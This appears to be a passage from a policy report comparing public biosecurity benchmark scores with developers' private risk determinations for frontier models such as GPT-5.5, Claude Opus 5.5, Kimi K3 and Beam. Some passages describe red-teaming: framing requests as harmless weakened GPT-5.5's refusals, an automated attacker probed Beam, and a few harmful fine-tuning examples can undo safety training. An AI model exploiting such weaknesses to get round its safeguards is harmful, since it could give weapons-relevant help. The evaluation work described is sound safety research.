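Repeating the test reduces this margin only slightly. Suppose a model always gets 45 of the 107 questions right, always gets 40 wrong, and gets each of the other 22 right half the time. Its average score is 52%. The margin is 9.5 points with one run and 8.8 with three. Even with thousands of runs it would still be 8.4, because repetition averages out luck on the 22 questions where the model's results vary, but not luck in which questions SecureBio chose.

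SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3% but doesn't define the ± figure. The figure is far too small to include uncertainty from the choice of questions and probably reflects variation between runs. Someone who took it as the full uncertainty would treat a two-point lead over another model as decisive.

The relevant margin of error depends on what the tester wants to know. NIST, the US standards agency, published a report on statistical models for AI evaluation in February 2026. According to a summary by Future Ethics, the report distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider class of questions that the benchmark represents. People who use VCT to judge risk care about the problems an attacker might face, which will differ from the test's 107 questions, so their margin needs to allow for the choice of questions. That allowance would be unnecessary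 if only those 107 questions mattered.

A paired comparison can detect smaller differences between models than comparing total scores can. The tester gives both models the same questions and compares their answers one question at a time. Suppose model A gets 56 of 107 questions right and model B gets 46, a lead of 9.3 points. If the tester knows only the two totals, the margin of error on that lead is about 13 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The question-by-question results might look like either column of this table.

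| | Models mostly agree | Models often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 42 questions | 26 questions |
| Only A right | 14 | 30 |
| Only B right | 4 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 47 | 31 |
| A's lead | 9.3 points | 9.3 points |
| 95% margin on the lead | ±7.6 points | ±12.8 points |

When the models mostly agree, A's lead is larger than its margin of error, which is good evidence that A is better at this kind of question. Many questions are easy or hard for both models, and pairing stops that shared difficulty from adding to the uncertainty. When the models often disagree, pairing barely helps, and A's lead could be chance.

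Pairing two models requires their results for each question, which testers rarely publish. Agarwal released these results on WMDP biology for three comparison models but not for Kimi K3, the model the audit was about. Readers can therefore pair GPT-4o with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but cannot pair either with Kimi K3. GPT-5.5 and Beam cannot be paired on their published VCT scores because they were tested on different sets of questions.

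### What an outside assessment should report

Many of these distortions would be visible if testers described what they did. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for this purpose, drafted with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: relevance to a threat, test construction and scoring, elicitation, results, comparison scores and interpretation. They wrote it for developers' reports on chemical and biological benchmarks and expect that it could easily extend to cyber tests. Outsiders can also apply most of it to their own work.

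STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can satisfy every criterion as long as it gives readers enough detail to see the flaws. The table adapts STREAM into a minimum standard for outside assessments. The rows on contamination and individual questions are additions, because STREAM's summary checklist has no separate item for either.

| What to report | What it lets readers check |
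|---|---|
| Threat model the test bears on | Whether the score is relevant to the feared attacker |
| Test version, number of questions used and how the tester chose them | Text-only subsets and revisions |
| Answer format, scoring rule and any change from the designers' method | Scores from easier or harder formats |
| Exact model, who hosted it and which filters were on | Whether the score reflects the model or the host |
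| Prompts, reasoning setting, length limit, tools and number of attempts | Whether the tester got the model's best performance |
| Numbers of refused, blocked and unfinished answers, with scores counting and excluding them | How much ability the raw score may hide |
| Number of runs and a margin that includes the choice of questions | Whether a lead could be chance |
| Expert or other comparison score, and how the people took the test | Whether people and models did the same task |
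| Release date of the questions and end date of the training data | Whether contamination was possible |
| Right or wrong on each question | Paired comparisons with other models |
| Score that would suggest the ability is present or absent, fixed before testing | Whether the tester chose the interpretation afterwards |

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the last row with an invented test on which people with an undergraduate science education score 60%. The tester states in advance that a model scoring below 60% probably lacks the dangerous ability, while one scoring above it needs further testing. Committing to this interpretation beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

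Even relatively open developers have fallen short of the standard. Reed and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report gave some or all of the required information. None gave an example question, a full account of the elicitation or a result that would have changed the developer's conclusion. *Evaluation Cards*, which examines more than 100,000 benchmark results from 5,816 models, also finds systematic gaps in reporting.

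Official guidance now covers outside testers too. NIST, which includes CAISI, invited comments through March 2026 on draft practices for automated benchmark tests. In July, an international network of AI institutes published a best-practice document with advice for third parties that run existing tests (NAAIMES, 2026).

STREAM allows a developer to withhold details that are too sensitive to publish if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in its report. Outside testers could do the same with restricted tests. For VCT, they could publish a numbered list marking each answer right or wrong, without the questions, so that others with SecureBio's permission to use the test could make paired comparisons.

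## Do public scores agree with developers' own evaluations?

In biology, public scores and developers' determinations usually agree. Developers tend to treat a model as dangerous if it clearly beats the experts at troubleshooting, and to clear it if it doesn't. This agreement supports the public tests less than it might seem to, because only a handful of models can be compared and developers often ran the same tests before they decided. In chemistry there is almost nothing to compare, because Anthropic and OpenAI each issue one determination for biology and chemistry together, and most of the tests they describe concern biology.

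### What private evaluations contain

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers ten evaluations of biological risk. Ho and Berg classify four of them, including LAB-Bench, as questions with fixed answers that software can grade. Most of the others need people to question the model, use it or grade its work.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model freely and follow up on its answers. SecureBio did this with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Three of its scientists, with 36 years of combined laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours talking with the models. They saw two behaviors that a test made up of separate questions would have missed. In one exchange, a model received a set of samples and a research aim, and proposed experiments that largely matched a real study not yet published. In another, a model misread a paper and kept defending the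 mistake until the expert pointed it out.

Anthropic's uplift trial for Opus 4 dealt only with written plans for acquiring a biological weapon, so it could not measure hands-on skill. Ho and Berg quote Anthropic's admission that it was unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates to the real world. The company said it had funded longer studies of laboratory skills and tacit knowledge.

Anthropic also uses long-form virology tasks, which appear again in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. They matter because an error in one step can spoil the whole result, which a quiz on the separate steps would not show.

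Developers can also provide a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI gave CAISI such a version of GPT-5.5, and CAISI tested whether it could help biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. CAISI found no broad increase in dangerous biological abilities over a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful without refusing. Outsiders with only the commercial product cannot repeat that comparison.

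Finally, developers write questions that have never been online. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists to write down 52 procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, the scientist had to change several steps significantly. The scientists wrote three questions about realistic mistakes in each procedure. A high score on those 156 questions is much harder to explain by memorisation than a high score on WMDP.

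Private tests can also saturate. *Section 2*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the model saturated many of the company's concrete evaluations. Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low therefore involved judgement calls.

### Why Claude Opus 5.5 stayed below the upper threshold

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for making known weapons and CB-2 for making novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that kept that model below CB-2. According to Anthropic, these weaknesses limit how far the model can stand in for scarce human experts.

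Anthropic had reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July, in its *System Card* (2026) for that model. According to *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, Anthropic found that the model wasted effort checking its own work and made its solutions too elaborate because it misjudged how much a task required. Yet it did slightly better than Claude Mythos 5 on virology.

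Public question sets are unlikely to reveal such faults, because each question already specifies how much the model should do. Anthropic's reasoning implies that a specialist's knowledge is not enough without the judgement to run a project, so GPT-5.5's lead over the experts on WCB, the test of rare knowledge, would not by itself show that it could replace a scarce specialist.

Anthropic has found the upper threshold harder to apply as models improve. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2, but called the judgement much less clear than before. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among its policy changes, so "below CB-2" may not mean quite the same thing for models released before and after the update.

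### Would the public scores have predicted the determinations?

The table compares six models. The figures for Amazon's Nova Premier come from *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), and those for Meta's Code World Model from the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in biology. For Beam, the last column gives Reflection's conclusion about uplift, which is the nearest equivalent to a threshold determination.

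| Model | Public scores | Private results | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | VCT: above the experts' 22.1% | People with the model scored 2.53 times as high in a planning trial | Could not rule out the lower CBRN threshold |
| Nova Premier, 2025 | WMDP biology 84%, WMDP chemistry 66%, ProtocolQA 48%, BioLP-bench 23% | Answered 78 of 120 expert-chosen prompts directly, with high accuracy | Below the critical threshold |
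| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | VCT 52.0%, MBCT 56.2%, HPCT 64.7%, WCB 53.2% | Below experts on unpublished questions about tacit knowledge | High |
| Code World Model, May 2026 | WMDP biology 78.1%, VCT (text only) 23.8%, MBCT 32.7%, HPCT 31.2% | Lowest of four models on all three of Meta's own question sets | Moderate |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5, June 2026 | Below GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's virology questions | At or above GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's unpublished tests | High, below Critical |
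| Beam, 2026 | VCT (text only) 52.0%, MBCT 48.5%, HPCT 61.0%, WCB 37.9% | Nine of ten beginners' plans scored zero | No material uplift for beginners |

Suppose an outsider had assumed that any model that clearly beats the experts at troubleshooting has reached its developer's lower threshold. The outsider would have flagged Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.5, as their developers did. They would have cleared Nova Premier, which scored far below the experts' scores of 79% on ProtocolQA and 38% on BioLP-bench, and Code World Model, which was roughly level with the experts. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is harder to place without an exact score, but the outsider would probably have grouped it with GPT-5.5.

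The rule fails for Beam. Its HPCT score is almost twice the expert reference and less than four points below that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI treats as High. The public scores may have overstated the danger, but Reflection's conclusion could also be wrong, since its planning trial was small and had no control group working without a model. The companies may also mean different things by dangerous help.

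A rule based on textbook knowledge would have done worse. Nova Premier and Code World Model both scored well above the experts' 60% on WMDP biology, so the rule would have flagged both, although their developers cleared them.

Neither rule would have predicted which models reach the upper thresholds. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on three of SecureBio's tests and all but one on the fourth, but OpenAI still classified it as High rather than Critical. Once a model has outscored every expert, the experts' scores cannot show how far it is from the upper thresholds.

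Determinations are also too coarse to show some differences that public tests measure. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treats all three GPT-5.6 models, from the flagship Sol to the cheapest, Luna, as High in biology and chemistry, even though their scores on a virology test may differ widely.

The label doesn't determine the safeguards either. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relies mainly on restricting access to approved organisations. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90% with help from outside filters.

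### Two assessments of GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 is the best case for a close comparison because SecureBio and OpenAI both published detailed results. SecureBio's scores look alarming because the model did better on VCT than any other model SecureBio had tested, and on MBCT it beat every model that had answered more than half the questions. But SecureBio did not say whether GPT-5.5 had reached OpenAI's High level or any other company's threshold.

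In conversations with SecureBio, GPT-5.5 usually discussed ideas but held back practical detail, a pattern the scores could not show. SecureBio thought this probably limited the model's help to beginners, but that experienced people might still use it to find the main obstacles in a project and choose a direction. Describing a request as harmless sometimes weakened the model's refusals, and SecureBio had not systematically tested how easily a determined user could get around them. It concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan remained a critical concern.

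OpenAI's own results are more mixed. The table covers six of its seven tests for biology and chemistry.

| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.5's result | Mark for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions from SecureBio | Above the mark | 22.1%, the median expert |
| Open-ended ProtocolQA, 108 questions | Below the mark | 54%, an expert reference |
| Tacit knowledge, unpublished questions | Below the mark | 80%, an expert reference |
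| Biochemistry | 32.3%, up 1.4 points on GPT-5.4 | A rise of 30 points |
| Recognising proteins that bind to a target | 0.4% | 50% |
| Designing DNA sequences | 13.8% | 80% |

The model fell short on at least five of the seven tests, so a reader who simply counted them would have placed it below High. SecureBio's public tests would have been a better predictor of OpenAI's decision than most of OpenAI's own tests.

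However, counting may be the wrong way to read the results. The High level concerns help for people with modest training, who are more likely to need troubleshooting advice than new proteins. The two design tests may matter more for Critical, which concerns experts. If so, the low scores on those tests are evidence that GPT-5.5 had not reached Critical, but they are little evidence of whether it had reached High.

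SecureBio's report is also a useful check on OpenAI's summary of it. OpenAI writes that SecureBio found stronger guardrails in GPT-5.5 than in OpenAI's previous leading model. But in its published report, SecureBio describes GPT-5.5's tendency to steer users towards safer answers as consistent with models such as GPT-5.4. SecureBio also draws no clear conclusion from the two models' refusal rates, which it measured under different filter settings. OpenAI may have summarised an earlier draft, but readers can notice the difference only because SecureBio published its report.

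### Why agreement is hard to test

Six models are too few to validate a rule. A rule that is right 60% of the time would still get all six correct about once in 20 tries. The six cases are also not fully independent, because OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind-5.5 from GPT-5.5.

Several determinations are precautionary. Suppose two companies each believe there is a 15% chance that their model has crossed the same threshold. One adds safeguards whenever the chance exceeds 10%, so it announces that it cannot rule out that its model has crossed the threshold. The other waits until the chance exceeds 50%, so it announces that its model is below the threshold. The two models could have identical scores and abilities, yet a public test would appear to be wrong about one of them.

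Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, although the 2.53-fold improvement in the model's planning trial was well short of the fivefold improvement the company had set as the mark of significant additional risk. The decision therefore did not follow directly from that private trial's result, let alone from a public score. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the likely uplift as limited but acknowledges uncertainty about this.

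Developers often use public tests in their own evaluations. Ho and Berg found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations in mid-2025, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and that the most common ones were public. In November 2025, Anthropic still listed LAB-Bench and a multimodal virology test for Claude Opus 4.5, along with an uplift trial and expert red-teaming. If a developer concluded that its model was dangerous partly because of a VCT score, that score is not an independent predictor of the developer's decision.

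The same few organisations work on both public tests and developers' own evaluations. SecureBio writes public tests and assesses OpenAI's models before release. Frontier Design helped develop the public benchmark B3 and worked with Meta on private questions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it also tested that model before release. The overlap is understandable because their expertise is scarce, but a mistaken idea about what makes a model dangerous could affect both public and private results.

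In a better study, researchers would choose a public test and a passing score in advance, apply them to many new models, and compare the results with determinations by developers who had not used the test. The study would need far more published determinations than now exist.

### Developers that rely on public tests themselves

Amazon assessed Nova Premier on biology and chemistry with four public tests: the two relevant parts of WMDP, ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench. Krishna and colleagues at Amazon report small improvements over the earlier Nova Pro on WMDP and larger ones on the two troubleshooting tests, from 34% to 48% on ProtocolQA and from 10% to 23% on BioLP-bench. They reassure readers that the WMDP scores fall within the 40–90% range typical of leading models, but that range is wide enough to include almost any capable model, whether or not it is safe.

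Amazon's threshold requires much more than a test score. A model crosses it by giving expert-level, interactive instruction that adds materially to public sources and enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Krishna and colleagues do not say what score on any of the four tests would suggest that a model has crossed it.

The determination therefore depended heavily on a review by Nemesys Insights, an outside firm. Its specialists chose 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery, and three of the specialists graded each answer blind. Nova Premier answered 78 prompts directly, including 44 that the specialists thought it should definitely have refused. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness.

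Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold. This is less reassuring than Amazon's headline that the model is safe to release, though both can be true. Nemesys reviewed only biology. For chemistry, the published evidence is a 66% score on WMDP, which cannot show whether the model would help anyone make a weapon.

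Meta compared Code World Model with three other open-weight models on WMDP, parts of LAB-Bench, BioLP-bench, three SecureBio tests and question sets of its own. It rated the risk as moderate because Code World Model did no better overall than the others. Meta did not try retraining the model to remove refusals or add dangerous skills, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is doubtful for open weights, since an attacker could download a version that somebody else had retrained.

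Meta also gave public and private questions to the same four models, so the two sets of scores can be compared directly. Its BioKnowledge questions concern practical work with less dangerous relatives of high-risk organisms and toxins. Its BioProtocol questions test whether a model can complete and correct laboratory procedures for similar stand-ins. The scores are percentages.

| Model | MBCT | HPCT | VCT, text only | BioKnowledge, several correct answers | BioProtocol |
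|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.4 | 48.1 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 50.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41.8 | 39.4 | 27.3 | 40.7 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 38.5 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 35.2 | 51.0 |
| Code World Model | 32.7 | 31.2 | 23.8 | 28.7 | 43.6 |

All three SecureBio tests rank the models in the same order as Meta's BioKnowledge questions. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so a match by chance is unlikely, although many of the gaps between scores are smaller than the margins of error. BioProtocol gives a different order, with Qwen3-Coder first and gpt-oss-120b close behind.

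An outsider with SecureBio's tests could have learned most of what the private scores showed for questions like those in Meta's BioKnowledge set. This is encouraging for public tests, but it compares only written tests, so it does not show that public scores would agree with an uplift trial or with the judgment of experts who spend hours questioning a model.

xAI's reasoning is harder to judge. Its Grok 4.1 card contains biology and chemistry results, as The Decoder reported, but readers would also need to know which score would have led xAI to treat the model as dangerous.

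A determination based on public tests may include few new measurements, but it still commits the developer to an interpretation of the results. Outsiders can check that interpretation if the developer says what result would have changed its mind. Meta's standard does this fairly well, because anyone with access to the tests can check whether Code World Model outscores the other three models. Outsiders can't check Amazon's interpretation in the same way, because they can't tell how much higher the scores would have had to be to change its determination.

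### The dispute over secrecy

Ho and Berg argue that private evaluations are so opaque that readers often cannot tell what they measure. Their main example is the fivefold threshold in the Claude Opus 4 trial. Participants with only the internet averaged 25%, so a fivefold improvement would require an average of:

5 × 25% = 125%

The threshold makes sense only if scores could exceed 100%, because a maximum of 100% would have limited the improvement to fourfold, too little for any model to reach the threshold. Anthropic did not give the range of possible scores or publish the grading scheme.

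Anthropic also gave the threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Ho and Berg guess that this is the improvement divided by the score with the model:

(125 − 25)/125 = 0.8

That would make it the same threshold in another form, so it does not explain where the fivefold figure came from.

Opus 4's 2.53-fold improvement on 25% is a score of about 63%. That improvement is only about half the fivefold threshold, but if nobody could score above 100%, its users had already achieved nearly two-thirds of the highest possible score.

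Publishing a threshold and a score does not always let readers interpret the result. OpenAI published a 50% threshold for its protein test, in which the model sees five candidates and only one binds to the target. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% with four attempts at each problem. If naming the right protein at least once in four attempts counts as a pass, a program that picked one at random each time would pass about 59% of the problems. GPT-5.5 was not told that only one candidate binds, so it may have named several and failed for that reason. Without the exact scoring rule, readers cannot tell how much the low score reflects poor knowledge of proteins.

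The usual defence of secrecy is that details could help an attacker. A published grading scheme for a weapons plan would come close to listing what a good plan contains. Even a breakdown of results could show an attacker which parts of a model's advice to trust. Ho and Berg accept that this concern is probably valid for some details, but say the right balance depends on whether an evaluation is meant to inform the public, governments or the company itself.

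Critics doubt that security concerns explain everything companies leave out. An attacker would gain little from knowing the highest possible score on a trial, how much effort went into eliciting the model's abilities, or what qualifications the red-teamers had. Companies also have a commercial reason to say less. The critics have the stronger case on these details.

Mowshowitz similarly criticises Google and Anthropic in *Claude Opus 4.5* for describing tests without giving the results, and in *GPT 5.5* he calls OpenAI's system card stingy compared with Anthropic's recent ones. He proposes that every laboratory run every other laboratory's tests. This would show whether a model that looks safe on its developer's private tests also looks safe on a competitor's, without making the questions public. Laboratories would have to trust their rivals with hazardous material and trust them not to train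 models on the questions.

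## Can a model be judged by comparing it with models already released?

A comparison can show that two models are about equally capable. It helps show whether they are dangerous only if someone has independently assessed at least one of them. Critics and developers still use comparisons without such an assessment. A critic may argue that a model has probably reached a dangerous level because it scores about the same as a model whose developer declared that it had reached that level. A developer may argue that its model adds little risk because people can already download others that score just as high.

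### From a model with a determination to one without

OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 60.0% on HPCT, the test on dangerous pathogens, and GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%. On MBCT, the molecular biology test, Kimi K3 scored 59.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 56.2%. OpenAI's levels apply only to its own models, but a critic could argue from these scores that Kimi K3 has also reached High. That argument works only if the tests measure whatever led OpenAI to its decision, the testers drew out both models' abilities equally well, and the two models have similar strengths and weaknesses.

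Two models with similar scores on a public test would not necessarily receive the same risk determination, because the developer may rely on other evidence. GPT-5.5 beat the expert mark on virology troubleshooting but fell short on at least five of OpenAI's seven tests. If OpenAI based its determination on troubleshooting, HPCT is a good test for comparing another model with GPT-5.5, but a similar HPCT score is much weaker evidence if OpenAI relied more on experts' conversations with the model.

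A developer's decision can also differ from what its published findings suggest. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on an earlier family of models, says that Gemini 2.5 Pro's technical answers were accurate and detailed, and that they could lower barriers for people with few resources at several stages of an attack. Google still concluded that the model had not reached its lower CBRN threshold. Its evidence included open-ended questioning led by specialists, which nobody could reconstruct from benchmark scores. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' frameworks, found their commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would decide. It is even harder to predict what a company would decide about a competitor's model.

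Unequal testing is a smaller problem here, because SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filter off and Reflection ran Kimi K3 at its highest reasoning effort. But the two organizations used different releases of HPCT.

The more serious difficulty is that Kimi K3 is an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge such a model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do through further training, not by how it performs on release day. The two models could therefore score the same even if attackers could eventually get Kimi K3 to do more than the other.

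Models with similar scores in one field can also differ widely in another. The Decoder reported weak cyber results for Kimi K3, so matching it to a closed model on general benchmarks would have overestimated its hacking ability. In biology, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.5 on MBCT but trailed it by about five points on WCB, the test of rare expert knowledge. That gap probably matters little for High, which concerns people with modest training, but it could matter for Critical.

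If each of the three assumptions has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, or 51%

If an assumption fails, the comparison is no longer good evidence that Kimi K3 reached High, although it may have. The conclusion also can't be stronger than the original determination. If a developer said only that it could not rule out a dangerous level, a similar score supports at most the same doubt about the second model.

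Developers can make this kind of comparison more safely between their own models. Anthropic had private results for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 when it kept Opus 5.5 below the company's upper threshold, partly because the two models were similar.

### How Reflection concluded that Beam's effect was "Limited"

In November 2026, Reflection rated Beam's effect on the risk from biological and chemical weapons as "Limited" under its Open Safety Framework. The *Beam Model Technical Report* defines this rating to mean that the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, or materially expand the threats people face, "relative to comparable open-weight models". The rating is therefore a judgement about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already available.

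For biology, Reflection used Beam's test scores, its refusals and the planning trial against Kimi K3 to conclude that Beam's abilities were within the range of existing open-weight models and that its contribution was immaterial. For chemistry, it relied on WMDP and an outside assessment. In both fields, it also considered real-world barriers to misuse and the wide availability of similar models.

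Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models' resistance to attack, did the outside testing. Its automated attacker could make up to 200 attempts at each of 50 biological and 50 chemical scenarios. Few attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in fewer than half of the scenarios. This is useful evidence about Beam's refusals, but only for the model as released.

The definition of "Limited" does not specify how large a difference would be material. It also does not address whether the comparison models are dangerous, so Beam could be rated Limited even if all 13 models could give an attacker serious help.

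### Had anyone assessed the comparison models?

Reflection compared Beam with 12 models, nine of which came from developers not listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists 12 companies with published safety frameworks. In the table, a dash means that the sources discussed in this report describe no hazard assessment by the developer or on its behalf.

| Developer | Comparison models | On METR's list? | Known assessment |
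|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | OpenAI judged it below High in biology |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer | Yes | – |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Yes | – |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling 1T | No | Outside testers compared it with existing open-weight models |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 | No | Security partners tested GLM-5.3 before Z.ai released the weights |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, V4 Flash, V4.1 Flash | No | – |
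| Moonshot | Kimi K3, Kimi K2.6 | No | – |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | No | – |

A company missing from the list may still have made a determination. The list is older than most of these models, and Z.ai and Concordia AI have since written a risk framework for open-weight models. But Reflection cites no determination for any of the 12 as grounds for its biology and chemistry ratings.

GPT-OSS-120B is the clearest example of a comparison model with its own determination. OpenAI judged it below High even after deliberately retraining it to be more dangerous. That judgement can't simply be applied to Beam, which scored about 13 points higher on HPCT than GPT-OSS-120B did when Meta tested it on an earlier release of the test. None of the four models that scored within a point of Beam has a known determination for biology.

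Such comparisons can become circular. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that outside testers found no abilities in Inkling that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allowed. Reflection then used Inkling as part of the baseline for Beam, and a later developer could add Beam to its baseline. Each company's comparison could be accurate even if no one had established that the models are safe.

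The baseline models also may not be low-risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave DeepSeek, which made three of the 12 models, a failing grade for safety, though the grade concerns the company's practices, not what its models know about pathogens. More directly, TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 could attack weakly defended company systems on its own, so a model that matched it in cyber attack would not be harmless.

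### The case for asking what a release changes

Supporters of marginal-risk reasoning argue that a decision should depend on its consequences. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one barely affects the attacker, but it does affect researchers who want to inspect the model and organisations that want to run it on their own computers to keep data private.

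*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, describes an early, six-step version of the method. An assessor specifies the threat, estimates the risk that would exist without open models, and examines existing defences. The assessor then presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties.

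That version starts from a world without open models, in which people still have closed models and older technologies. Reflection started from a world in which the other open-weight models were already available, which is better for predicting what releasing Beam would change. The earlier approach is better for judging how much risk open-weight models have added altogether.

Reflection's scores strongly support its conclusion on the question it asked. Since an attacker can combine open-weight models, one way to measure Beam's contribution is by how much it raised the best score of any model in the group. Across the four biology question sets, the two agentic tasks and WMDP chemistry, Beam raised the best score only on HPCT, by one answer.

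However, test scores don't measure how much a model costs to run. Reflection advertises that Beam needs three to four times less computing power to run than many models of its class. A model with no more hazardous knowledge than its rivals could still make that knowledge available to more people if it is cheaper to run. Beam has 501 billion parameters and still needs substantial hardware, so the savings may make little difference to an individual attacker. They would matter more to a group with some money and technical skill.

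Such systematic comparisons have been rare. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that most research did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models, and Tse and colleagues make a similar complaint about recent evaluations. Reflection deserves credit for testing 13 models under largely the same conditions, though its results cannot establish absolute risk.

### How small steps add up

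Suppose a model scores 30% on a 100-question test, and each later release scores three points higher than the one before.

| Release | Score | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | – | – |
| 1st successor | 33% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 4th successor | 42% | 3 points | 12 points |
| 7th successor | 51% | 3 points | 21 points |
| 10th successor | 60% | 3 points | 30 points |

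A lead of three questions out of 100 is usually too small to distinguish from chance. Each of the ten developers could therefore honestly report that its model made no material difference, even though the best available score would have doubled.

Comparing each model with a fixed reference point would reveal the change. If developers agreed to run a new assessment whenever a model scored at least ten points above the last fully assessed one, the fourth successor would trigger it. No model triggers a new assessment when each developer compares its model only with the previous release.

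Something similar may have happened with HPCT. In a report dated May 2026, Meta cleared Code World Model, which scored 31.2%, by comparing it with three open-weight models, the best of which scored 48.1%. Reflection used much the same reasoning to clear Beam, which scored almost 30 points more than Code World Model. Beam's closest rival scored 60.7%.

Those figures overstate how quickly the baseline moved, because all of Meta's comparison models dated from 2025. The two companies also used different releases of HPCT. Both conclusions could be correct as statements about marginal risk, but they do not show that the risk from open-weight models stayed the same between the two comparisons.

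Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound even when each release looks acceptable on its own. They recommend that developers periodically review whether the overall trend means the threshold for release should change. A developer could object that changing the threshold would be unfair to whoever releases the tenth model, since withholding that model would lower the best available score only from 60% to 57%. This objection is partly valid, so the limit would have to apply to every developer, and a single company's comparison is a poor basis for setting it.

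### Equal scores with different safeguards

Beam and GLM-5.2 scored almost the same on HPCT, but in Reflection's own safety tests, Beam refused or redirected 83.3% of harmful requests about biological weapons, compared with 57.0% for GLM-5.2. Beam as released may therefore be less useful than GLM-5.2 to someone who can only type questions into a chatbot.

This advantage is easily lost. Tse and colleagues point out that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and that an attacker can get the model to write those examples.

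Safeguards matter even more when a developer compares an open-weight model with a closed one. OpenAI can monitor how people use GPT-5.5, block requests and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model with the same scores can do none of this once the model is on someone else's computer. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. For the same reason, the argument that "this ability is already available" is weaker when only closed models have it. Reflection avoided this problem by choosing an open-weight baseline.

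### Releases that nobody can recall

A dangerous ability that the tests missed is much harder to deal with in an open-weight model than in a closed one, because nobody can recall released weights, while the developer of a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw it. If a truly equivalent model is already in circulation, withholding a second one does not make the first recoverable. Irreversibility is a stronger objection to release when the comparison is uncertain, or when a model is the first to reach a new level of ability. The first developer to reach that level cannot say that others have already released the same ability, but if it releases its model, every later developer can use that excuse.

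*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that decisions about openness should depend on demonstrated safety and the risk in context, not on ideology or precedent. It proposes tiers of access instead of a choice between open and closed. Z.ai took a middle course with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after safety evaluations were complete. Z.ai co-wrote that paper, so this is partly the company's account of its own conduct. A staged release gives outsiders time to find a dangerous difference that the scores missed while the developer can still act on it.

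### What the EU's code accepts

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models accepts some arguments by comparison, but with stricter conditions. Its safety and security chapter lets a company treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, which can reduce the testing the company has to do.

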